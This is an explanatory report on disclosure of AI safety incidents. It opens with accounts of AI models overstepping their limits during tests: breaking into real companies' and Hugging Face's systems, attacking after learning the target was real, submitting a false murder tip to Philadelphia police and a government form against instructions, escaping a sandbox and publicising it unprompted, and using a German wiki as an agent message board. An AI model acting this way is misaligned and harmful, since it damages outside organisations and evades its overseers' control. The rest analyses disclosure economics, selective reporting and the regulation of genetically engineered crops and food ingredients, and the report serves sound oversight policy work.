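| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system. | Anthropic, after its first search had missed it | Anthropic notified those affected and told the public in September. |
| From April: three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could not reach one of them, and told the public on 30 July. |
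| By July: OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. | Anthropic's account of the episode does not say. | OpenAI told the public on 21 July. |
| 18 July: Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police. | Anthropic | Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October. |
| By September: AI agents filled a German wiki with messages to each other. | Outside researchers | The researchers told the public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. |

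On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. This led to several of the other disclosures. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic found three cases, all from hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left them connected. Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it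 identified the target as real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the search. The press could not have found out independently either, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes its account to the company.

Anthropic's own first review missed a separate batch of transcripts (records of what a model did), according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found the January case. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner.

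Anthropic's interpretation changed too. In July it mostly blamed the test setup, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". When it later edited a Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic then called the models' actions misaligned, though it stressed that they had stuck to the exercises they were given. It published the transcript so that others could examine it.

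The July summary gave a milder picture of Mythos 5 than the later correction did. Anthropic made the correction voluntarily, but only after more work on the underlying data showed it was needed. In July the company was also discussing an outside review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, would have access to all the transcripts. Such a review can check the company's interpretation, but it still depends on the company's records and consent.

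The German wiki incident is the only one in the table for which the evidence was on a public website. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts there by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been using the wiki as a message board during a research task. Outsiders could discover the incident and count the posts without anyone's permission, which they could not do for a break-in recorded only in a company's transcripts.

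Sometimes a model's own actions alert the company. In an earlier test, Anthropic told a version of Mythos to try to escape from a closed computing environment. The supervising researcher was in a park when an email from the model revealed that it had succeeded. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its system card, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*.

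### Philadelphia's false tip

The October disclosures concerned less serious behaviour, but on government websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

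Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the tip, and published its findings two days later. The police were angry about the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

The police had received the tip in July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it probably did little harm. But nothing in the records showed that an AI model had submitted it.

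Fortune's account does not include the date Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear how much of the 81-day delay to blame on slow detection and how much on slow reporting. The company can act quickly, since in the July cases it notified the victims three days after finding the last of the break-ins. If it found the Philadelphia tip only in October, its monitoring was the problem, but the police have a stronger complaint if it found the tip in August.

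Other cases in the October report came from the same review, which Anthropic began in July. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, the unauthorised actions included using a flaw in a university's website to download data and sending a form to a government agency against instructions. Anthropic said an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, it went to the real website and submitted the form there.

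Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the agencies publicly because some of those affected had asked it not to. The request was reasonable, but it means the public cannot ask most of the agencies whether they agree with the company's account. Philadelphia's police could confirm their part of the account because that incident was public.

### What the companies deserve credit for

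Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed things that embarrassed them. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the July break-ins, since the victims it contacted had noticed nothing, but it published dates, described its own monitoring failures, and encouraged other developers to search their records. It also stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. OpenAI deserves credit for going first, and in September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

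These disclosures make it hard to compare companies. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report, and could look safer than Anthropic. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, not looked for them, or decided not to mention them.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration took a more active approach after Anthropic disclosed the incidents on government systems. The voluntary disclosure therefore helped to produce a mandatory reporting requirement. Such a requirement makes it harder for a company to withhold an incident it knows about, but the company has to find the incident first. Anthropic had every reason to be thorough when it searched its own records, yet it took until September to report a break-in from January.

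## Why does a company's silence not reveal what it is hiding?

According to one economic theory, outsiders could usually tell whether a silent company has something to hide, but the theory depends on several conditions that AI developers and their regulators rarely meet. Its logic is sound. If outsiders assume the worst about any company that stays silent, every company with something better to report will report it, even if no law requires it to.

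### How silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. A buyer can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have got a better price by saying there were at least three. By the same logic, if the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six.

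Suppose many AI developers have each tested a model and given it a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can publish its score, with proof, or stay silent. Observers value a silent developer's model at the average score they expect among all silent developers, and every developer wants the highest valuation it can get.

If nobody published, observers would value every model at 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing, and one with a score of 80 would gain 30 points. Once they have all published, the silent developers have scores between 0 and 50, so observers value silence at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which cuts the value of silence to 12.5. The value halves at every step and falls below 1 at the sixth halving.

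Suppose developers publish only if they score above a cut-off, *t*. The silent developers then average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* = *t*/2, which is true only if *t* is zero. Everyone except the very worst developer therefore publishes, a result economists call *unravelling*.

Nobody has to go through these steps in real time. Grossman's buyers have never dealt with the seller before and work out the answer by reasoning alone. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), proved a similar result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a regulator does best by being extremely sceptical of a firm, and the firm responds by disclosing everything relevant.

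Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. He told readers to treat this policy conclusion with "extreme caution", since his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

### When some developers have no test result

The buyer of the apples knows that the seller has counted them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered what happens if the party expected to disclose information may not have any.

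Imagine 200 developers. Half have tested their models, and their scores again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other half have no test results, and observers cannot tell which developers have tested. An untested model could have any score, so observers expect 50 on average.

If everyone is silent, observers value each model at 50, so the 50 tested developers with higher scores publish. The silent group is then 100 untested models with an expected score of 50 and 50 tested models with an average of 25. Its overall average is (100 × 50 + 50 × 25) / 150, or about 41.7. At the same stage in the earlier example, the value of silence had dropped to 25. The few tested developers who scored between 41.7 and 50 now publish too, but this lowers the average only to about 41.4, where the process stops.

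The exact cut-off comes from the same condition as before, that a developer at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent. The untested models contribute 100 × 50 = 5,000 points to the silent group's total. There are *t* tested developers below the cut-off, because the 100 scores are spread over 100 points. They average *t*/2, so they contribute *t*²/2 points. The silent group has 100 + *t* members, and its average must equal *t*:

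*t* = (5,000 + *t*²/2) / (100 + *t*)

Multiplying both sides by 100 + *t* gives 100*t* + *t*² = 5,000 + *t*²/2. Subtracting *t*²/2 from both sides and dividing by 100 gives:

*t* + *t*²/200 = 50

This is the same as (*t* + 100)² = 20,000, so *t* is the square root of 20,000 minus 100, or about 41.4.

About 41 of the 100 tested developers therefore stay silent and pass as untested. One with a score of 5 is valued at 41. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes such firms as riding "on the coattails" of firms that do not know their own risks. This hurts the untested developers, whose models should be valued at 50 but are also valued at 41.

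The observers correctly infer that about 29% of the silent developers are hiding a low score, but they do not know which ones. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other proportions.

| Developers with no test result | Value of silence | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 48.7 | 5% |

The score that outsiders assign to a silent developer is also the percentage of tested developers who hide their scores. Even if only one developer in 100 is untested, the lowest-scoring 9% of tested developers can hide their results. If testing is rare, almost half of tested developers can hide their results, and outsiders will treat them almost as if they had not been tested.

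Everyone knows that the leading frontier AI companies test their models, but outsiders often do not know whether a company ran a particular test. The company behind Tern, the fictional model, left out the round in which Tern could search the web and did far better on virus tasks. To an outsider, that omission looks the same as never having run the round. For some specific dangers, the third or fourth row may therefore describe frontier AI more realistically than the top row.

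A careful developer cannot easily clear up the confusion, because it can publish the records of a test but has no comparable way to prove that no other records exist. Polinsky and Shavell assume that even an independent auditor could not certify a firm's ignorance. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common thread in several models is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the party holding it cannot prove that it has no more.

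### Choosing which results to publish

Most AI companies publish something, so they more often report selected results than stay completely silent. Milgrom's proof assumes the decision-maker can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledged was extreme.

Milgrom also studied a version in which the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data and the salesman may report only the most favourable ones. The buyer can still correct for this, because he knows how many pieces of data there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one he has seen. Someone reading a system card usually doesn't know how many pieces of data the company has.

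The number of tests matters a lot. Suppose that luck alone determines each result, and that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the best three will typically report an average of about 82, although the average of all ten should be about 50. A reader who believes the developer ran only three tests will be badly misled, and checking the three records will not help, because all three results are genuine.

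*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes how a trader can hide a run of poor early returns by pretending to have started later, if investors do not know how long the trader was operating in private. Drug companies could similarly leave trials unpublished, and an AI developer can hide poor early results by calling that round of testing a rehearsal.

### When disclosure is hard to verify or costly

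Grossman's theorem covers claims that somebody can easily check after the sale, such as the number of oranges in a box. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best" and a patient would need years of medical training to judge. The claim that Tern gives a novice no meaningful help in making a virus is hard to check for some of the same reasons. A developer can publish a test score, but observers may disagree about whether the test measured meaningful help.

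Grossman's solution for such products is a warranty. A buyer cannot judge how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down, so a full warranty makes its hidden quality much less important. A seller who offers less invites suspicion. Polinsky and Shavell reach a related result for strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk, so compulsory disclosure makes no difference to them.

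Neither solution fits the worst AI risks well. Compensation works only if the company can afford it, and a severe cyberattack or an epidemic could cost far more than any developer owns. The victims may also be people who never bought the product. Customers then have less reason to avoid a risky model, so a silent developer may lose few sales.

Disclosure can also hurt a company. Suppose that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points. If developers that score below *t* stay silent, outsiders will assume that a silent developer has the average score of that group, *t*/2. A developer at the cut-off gets *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* is 20, so the worst fifth of developers stay silent. The harm can go beyond the expense of preparing a report, and some vendors that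 sell AI to local governments left answers out because competitors might read them.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models why frontier AI laboratories might withhold safety warnings. A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the people who would defend against it, but rivals can use the warning to infer something about how far its research has got. A rival may respond by investing sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories more, so in Ding's model they withhold warnings more often. A silent laboratory might therefore be the one furthest ahead, with the most dangerous capabilities to report.

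Paying laboratories to report does not fully solve this problem, because in one of the model's equilibria a larger subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up a rival. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can sharply reduce that risk. This is a theoretical reason to let developers report privately to a body such as CAISI.

Unravelling also depends on the observer's suspicion having consequences for the company. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty can refuse to pay, but CAISI cannot delay a release. Its staff might correctly infer that a developer was hiding a bad result, but the developer would face no penalty unless another part of the government acted or customers took notice.

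### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to give it to a receiver, who then acted with or without it. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the information that senders had withheld.

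If unravelling had worked, the senders would have disclosed nearly everything. Instead, they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so confusion alone does not explain the withholding. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

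Government testers probably know more about strategic silence than the participants in the experiment did, but the laboratory game was simple, while an AI developer can choose among hundreds of tests and several ways of scoring each. The finding about feedback is also worrying for AI oversight, because a regulator can learn to distrust silence by repeatedly discovering what companies withheld, but under a voluntary scheme it may never find out.

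A company can benefit from silence even if only some observers are gullible. In the earlier example, where every developer has a score and publishing is free, if a quarter of observers always value silence at 50 and the rest value it correctly at *t*/2, a silent developer's average valuation is 12.5 + 0.375*t*. This equals *t* when *t* is 20, so the worst fifth of developers can hide. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly finds that if a small fraction of consumers always assume a product is very safe, firms make higher profits and have less reason to disclose.

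### Might compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

The obvious remedy is to require companies to publish their test results, good or bad. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this is better if companies already have the results. But they object that companies choose whether to run tests, and a company that must publish bad results has less reason to test.

In the example with 200 developers, an untested developer gets a valuation of 41.4 under voluntary disclosure. A developer that runs a test can publish a high score or hide a low one, so before it knows the result it can expect an average valuation of about 58.6. Testing therefore raises its expected valuation by about 17 points. Under compulsory disclosure, an untested developer gets 50, because nobody suspects it of hiding anything. A developer that tests must publish the result and can also expect 50 on average. Testing no longer raises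 its expected valuation, so any developer that has to pay for a test will skip it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, testing still has some value for a firm under compulsory disclosure, because knowing its product's risk helps the firm set a better price. That value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, testing under compulsory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so firms will test too little.

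Some of the extra tests under a voluntary system produce good news, which firms publish. Consumers then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from the bad news firms hide. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society, but they could not find a simple rule for when each is better.

Their argument is in one respect stronger for AI. In their model, a product's risk doesn't change, but an AI developer that privately discovers a dangerous flaw may be able to fix it. A disclosure law that discouraged testing could therefore leave the flaw in place. Grossman adds that a duty to disclose every important fact can lead sellers to publish enormous amounts of irrelevant material to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes the useful facts harder to find.

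But the benefit that Polinsky and Shavell identify comes from companies publishing good news, and a government worried about dangerous AI mainly needs the bad news. AI developers also have commercial reasons to run many tests, since they cannot sell a model as good at programming without measuring how well it programs. A disclosure law would be most likely to discourage tests that have little use except to reveal a danger, such as tests of whether a model can help a novice make a virus.

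### Adding a duty to test

A government can respond by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results. Once a test is mandatory, a developer can't excuse a missing score by saying it never ran the test, and the missing score is evidence of a violation. Polinsky and Shavell accept that their objection would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that any regulator knows enough to do so.

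A company could pass every required test and still know nothing about an obvious danger. American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress manufacturers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic.

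AI regulators would have the same problem with products that change much faster than mattresses. A rule requiring virus tests might have covered Tern only without web access and missed the round of testing that mattered. The regulator would need staff who could choose relevant tests, revise them as models improved, and tell a serious test from a half-hearted one. A developer can comply with a testing rule and still get a reassuring result by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

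A less demanding rule would make companies disclose which tests they had run but let them choose the tests. That would remove the uncertainty in Dye's example, but *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) shows how it could leave observers worse off. In the paper's basic model, a company can gather evidence for free but must pay to prove the result to others. If observers cannot see what evidence the company gathers, and proof is cheap enough, the company looks for evidence and certifies good results. If they can see, the company chooses to learn effectively nothing, because observers then know that it has no bad result to hide.

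Even with a good list of required tests, the regulator has to know whether a company holds other results. Polinsky and Shavell, in their case for compulsory disclosure, assume that the state can sometimes discover what a firm knows. They point out that the state, unlike a private auditor, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. CAISI has no subpoena power. If Congress required AI companies to disclose all their safety results but gave no agency the power to look for missing ones, Tern's company could publish the two reassuring rounds and say there had never been a third.

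## What did regulators learn about genetically engineered crops?

Genetically engineered crops are plants whose DNA scientists alter directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The FDA has run a voluntary review of these crops since the 1990s. Companies decide whether to consult the agency before selling food from a new crop, and they run the safety tests and write up the results themselves. Government auditors and an advocacy group have examined some of the FDA's files, so there is unusually good evidence of what the agency saw.

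### How an FDA consultation works

In 1992, the FDA adopted a policy of judging each engineered food by its characteristics, not by the technique used to make it, because it knew of no evidence that such foods were riskier as a class than others. Food additives need approval before sale, but the agency presumed that transferred genes, and proteins similar to those people already eat, were "generally recognized as safe", which exempted them from approval. Mayne (2015), then head of the FDA's food safety centre, told the Senate in *Statement of Susan Mayne, Ph.D* that the agency had approved only one substance from an engineered plant as an additive in human food.

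A consultation usually begins with a meeting early in the crop's development, where the company describes the crop and FDA scientists suggest tests. A company that has been through the process with a similar crop can skip this meeting.

The company then tests the crop, typically checking whether the new gene comes from a source of allergens or toxins, whether the gene's protein resembles a known allergen, whether that protein breaks down in simulated stomach fluid, and whether the crop's nutrients have changed. It sends the FDA a summary of its assessment. The agency's specialists read the summary and may ask for explanations or more data.

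When the specialists are satisfied, the FDA tells the company in a letter that it has no further questions. The FDA also uses the letter to remind the company that the company remains legally responsible for the food's safety, according to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*.

In a typical letter, the FDA wrote that it understood the developer to have concluded that its food "does not raise issues that would require pre-market review or approval". The letter does not approve the crop or certify that it is safe. The agency relies on the company's tests and cannot require more data from the company unless it treats part of the crop as a food additive, but it can take an unsafe food off the market later.

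### The data behind the summaries

*Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how much the FDA could verify. Officials at a large biotechnology company told the auditors that each submission drew on raw data, detailed interpretations of the data, and summaries of those interpretations. According to the report, the FDA had read the summaries and sometimes the interpretations, but never the raw data. The FDA already reviewed raw data for new drugs. It was free to request the data for genetically engineered crops too, and companies could generally supply it easily.

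FDA officials saw no need to do this routinely for crops. They pointed out that submitting false data is a crime, and that a team of specialists, including a toxicologist, a chemist and a nutritionist, read every submission. The threat of prosecution is a good reason to trust that companies did not invent results. It does less to stop a company from choosing a lenient test or leaving out an awkward detail, since neither requires falsifying anything.

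Gurian-Sherman reviewed FDA files for *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, a 2003 report from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer advocacy group. Food allergens often resist digestion, so developers mix the new protein with pepsin, a stomach enzyme, and see how quickly it breaks down. In one example from the files, the developer of an engineered soybean reported that the new protein broke down rapidly, but the company's summary did not give the amount of pepsin used.

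The developer later published a study of the same protein that did give the amount of pepsin used, about 1,650 parts to one part of protein. International guidance from 2001 recommends about 6.5 to one, so the study used roughly 250 times the recommended amount. More enzyme makes a protein look easier to digest. The guidance came too late for the company to follow, but several earlier studies of other proteins had used far less pepsin.

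The summary did not include the ratio, so the FDA could not have questioned it. Nobody knows whether the soybean protein would have survived a tougher test, and the published study may not describe exactly the same experiment as the summary.

GAO recommended that the FDA randomly obtain raw data from companies to check that their summaries were complete and accurate. The FDA agreed that occasional audits would reassure the public and said it would consider them along with the comments on a rule it had proposed the year before. GAO warned that such rules could take years and urged the FDA not to wait.

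The FDA never carried out the recommendation. In October 2007, officials said they had discussed it but had no firm plan or timetable, citing staffing constraints and other priorities. GAO then marked it "Closed – Not Implemented". The FDA did adopt the auditors' other recommendation, to explain its decisions more fully in its memos. The public therefore got a better account of the FDA's reasoning, but the agency still relied on the companies' summaries.

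The consultations showed that a reviewer who asks good questions can uncover problems without raw data, including some the developer did not know about. One company had engineered a tomato to ripen slowly and assumed that only a certain segment of DNA had moved into the plant. When the FDA asked for proof, the company's tests showed that additional DNA had moved too, which led to a more thorough analysis. In another case, the FDA doubted a company's measurements of tomatine, a natural toxin in tomatoes, and the company found a laboratory with a better method.

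### When companies declined to answer

Gurian-Sherman, a former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientist, examined 14 of the 53 consultations that the FDA had completed by 2001. The FDA had asked for more information in six of them, and the developer did not provide it in three of those six. All three crops were corn varieties engineered to make a protein that kills insects.

| Crop | What the FDA wanted | What the developer did |
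|---|---|---|
| MON 809 corn, 1996 | Data on the nutrients in the leaves and stalks, which cattle eat | It replied that it had none. |
| Event 176 corn, 1995 | More information on the nutritional value of the same parts of the plant | It sent figures for protein but not for other nutrients, and argued that any nutritional problem would have affected how the plants grew. |
| Cry1F corn, 2001 | The minimum and maximum values for each nutrient measurement | It replied that they would "not significantly enhance the data set". |

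These files are hard to reconcile with FDA officials' statement to GAO that companies had always cooperated when the agency found their data insufficient. GAO's auditors looked at only five submissions and did not independently check the FDA's controls, so Gurian-Sherman's evidence is better on this point. The accounts may differ partly because the FDA could not require an answer and so had good reason to ask politely. It told the developer of Event 176 that more data would be "helpful", and officials may not have counted that suggestion as a finding that the data were insufficient.

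The three refusals came from only six requests, too few to show how often companies refuse the FDA. Gurian-Sherman chose files that would allow comparisons between similar crops, not a random sample. The missing data concerned nutrition, mostly of cattle feed, rather than toxins or allergens.

In these cases the FDA knew exactly what was missing, unlike an observer who cannot tell whether a silent company has run a test, but the agency could do little about it. With MON 809, it limited its usual "no further questions" statement to the grain, so it did not give an assurance it could not support. It took no regulatory action over the leaves and stalks.

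Gurian-Sherman also found obvious errors that the FDA had missed in three of the 14 submissions. Two of those submissions were for a tomato and a cantaloupe with a gene from a virus that infects bacteria. Their developer argued that people were already exposed to the gene's protein because the virus was present in the human gut and in drinking water, but the papers it cited mentioned neither the virus nor the protein in those places. The company had attached the papers, so reviewers could have caught the mistake by reading them, without any more data.

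### Were the crops safe?

Neither review found that an engineered crop on sale had harmed anyone. Gurian-Sherman wrote that the crops then on the market "appear to be safe" to eat, and worried mainly about more complicated crops to come. GAO asked experts to rate the companies' safety tests. One rated them "fair", and the rest rated them "good" or "very good". Some of these experts worked for companies such as Monsanto and DuPont, but others came from universities and consumer groups, including CSPI.

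Companies also had their own reasons to avoid selling a dangerous food. FDA officials knew of one case in which a developer had transferred an allergen gene from Brazil nuts into a crop. The developer found the allergen in its own tests before submitting the crop to the FDA, and abandoned the project. Company testing succeeded in this case, and the FDA's limited access to data did not affect the outcome.

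In 2004, the National Academy of Sciences reported that engineered foods posed no greater safety risk than other foods. Mayne expressed the same confidence in 2015, after the FDA had evaluated more than 150 engineered foods.

A subtle long-term harm would be difficult to detect, though. The experts GAO consulted considered long-term monitoring unnecessary, because they had no plausible theory of what the harm would be. They also considered it practically impossible, because researchers would need to compare people who ate engineered foods with people who did not, and American shoppers could not tell which foods were which. Some of them concluded that a good assessment before sale was the best protection. That makes the FDA's failure to check any raw data more serious, even though the assessments seem to have been correct.

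### The proposal to make notice compulsory

The FDA doubted that a voluntary scheme would be enough for future crops. In January 2001, its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* proposed requiring developers to notify the agency and submit safety information at least 120 days before selling an engineered food.

The FDA believed that every developer with a genetically engineered food on the American market had consulted it first. But genetic engineering was advancing quickly, and the agency expected that companies would add substances with no history of safe use in food. It had held three public meetings in 1999 and received more than 35,000 written comments. Some people worried that companies might stop telling the FDA about new foods. Others complained that the agency disclosed each consultation only when it was over.

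The proposal to require developers to notify the FDA would have closed any gap in coverage. Gurian-Sherman supported its greater openness but argued that it would not fundamentally change the reviews, because the FDA would still work from the developer's summary. CSPI instead wanted Congress to require safety approval and to let the FDA demand any data it needed.

The FDA expected to finish the rule as early as the 2003 fiscal year, but it never put the requirement into effect. Consultation was still voluntary when GAO returned to the subject in 2016, and the FDA reaffirmed that approach in its February 2024 guidance. In the same guidance, the FDA offered a voluntary meeting before sale to developers of gene-edited plants, whose DNA has been changed at chosen points.

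Companies have continued to take part in FDA's voluntary consultations. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) counted 108 completed consultations by November 2015, and FDA officials knew of no engineered product intended for the market that had skipped the process. Developers have a commercial reason to take part because the letter FDA sends after a consultation helps them sell their crops.

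The FDA's belief that no company avoided its voluntary review deserves less suspicion than such beliefs usually do, because other agencies also oversaw these crops and the FDA did not have to detect every new crop alone. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) required companies to get permission for field trials of most engineered crops and published its decisions to release crops from regulation, 118 of them by October 2015. The EPA required companies to register any pesticide that a plant produced. A company would have had trouble bringing most engineered crops to market without some part of the government knowing. The FDA's high participation rate is therefore weaker evidence that a voluntary scheme would work without compulsory ones beside it.

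### The Agriculture Department's 2020 rule

USDA regulates engineered plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which deals with risks to plants and agriculture, not food safety. In May 2020, APHIS replaced its old regulations with the SECURE rule, which exempted engineered plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. The rule also exempted plants whose new traits worked in ways that APHIS had already found posed no plant-pest risk.

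A developer could decide for itself that its plant was exempt and sell it without telling APHIS that the plant existed. Asking the agency for written confirmation was optional. If the developer also skipped the FDA's consultation, neither agency would necessarily know about the plant. CSPI said that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now "escape any oversight". The grain and feed industry's trade association also complained that the rule did not provide enough transparency and could disrupt trade. USDA reported that its new process had shortened some reviews to an average of about 41 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

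Farm and conservation groups sued, and a federal court in California vacated the rule on 2 December 2024. But the government won on two of their claims: that the exemptions unconstitutionally handed its authority to private companies, and that the rule had failed to carry out instructions in a 2008 farm law, as National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* (2024) reports.

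The groups won under the Plant Protection Act, which covers plant pests and noxious weeds. A plant pest injures plants or causes disease in them, while a noxious weed is a plant that can damage crops, livestock, public health or the environment. The court held that APHIS had acted arbitrarily and capriciously by leaving its authority over noxious weeds out of the rule and by adopting the exemptions based on conventional breeding.

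APHIS's earlier statements had made its 2020 rule harder to defend. *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that the agency had proposed in 2008 and again in 2017 to consider whether engineered plants might become noxious weeds. In 2017 the agency wrote that looking only at plant-pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks" from these plants. That year's proposal also exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, but it kept a way to oversee any exempt plant that might be a pest. The 2020 rule dropped both the assessment of weed risk and that safeguard.

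APHIS lost because of the exemptions it adopted and what it left out of the rule, so the ruling did not set a general ban on letting companies judge whether a rule applies to them.

### The rules in 2026

The ruling restored the regulations APHIS used before May 2020, but it applied only to the future, so earlier confirmations and active permits remained valid. APHIS restarted the old procedures between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

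Under these regulations, a developer must get a permit, or in simpler cases notify APHIS, before moving an engineered plant between states or releasing it into the environment. This applies if the plant, the source of its new gene or the means of inserting that gene is a plant pest, or if APHIS has reason to believe that the engineered plant is one. To have these controls lifted, the developer must petition APHIS and show that the plant poses no plant-pest risk. In August 2026, APHIS deregulated an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*).

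The old rules may not last, because USDA planned to publish a replacement in 2026, in which it would consider exemptions or simpler procedures for some low-risk plants. In May, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether APHIS should continue to treat engineered organisms differently from conventional ones.

The old rules also have a coverage gap. Most early engineered crops contained DNA from a plant pest, usually because developers used a bacterium to insert the new genes. Newer techniques can change a plant without leaving any such DNA in it, and GAO warned in 2016 that USDA lacked the authority under these rules to assess the risks of those crops. A developer can ask APHIS whether its plant is regulated, through a procedure called "Am I Regulated?", but is not required to.

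## How were food ingredients sold without the regulator's knowledge?

Since 1958, companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new preservative, sweetener or flavouring is safe and put it in American food without telling the FDA. In 2026 the agency could only estimate that between 1,000 and 3,000 substances had entered human and animal food this way. The FDA usually knew about engineered crops, though it saw little of the data behind them, but it did not know that many food ingredients were being sold at all.

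### The 1958 exemption

In 1958, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before using a new food additive. To approve one, the agency must be reasonably certain that the intended use will do no harm. But Congress exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use, based on scientific evidence or common use in food before 1958. These substances are called GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"). The same exemption spared most engineered crops from needing approval.

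The safety standard for a GRAS substance is no lower than for an additive. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a 2026 proposal to change the system, explains that the evidence must be of the same quantity and quality as for an additive, and that the safety data must be public. Outside experts should therefore be able to check any GRAS conclusion, but only if they know a company has reached one.

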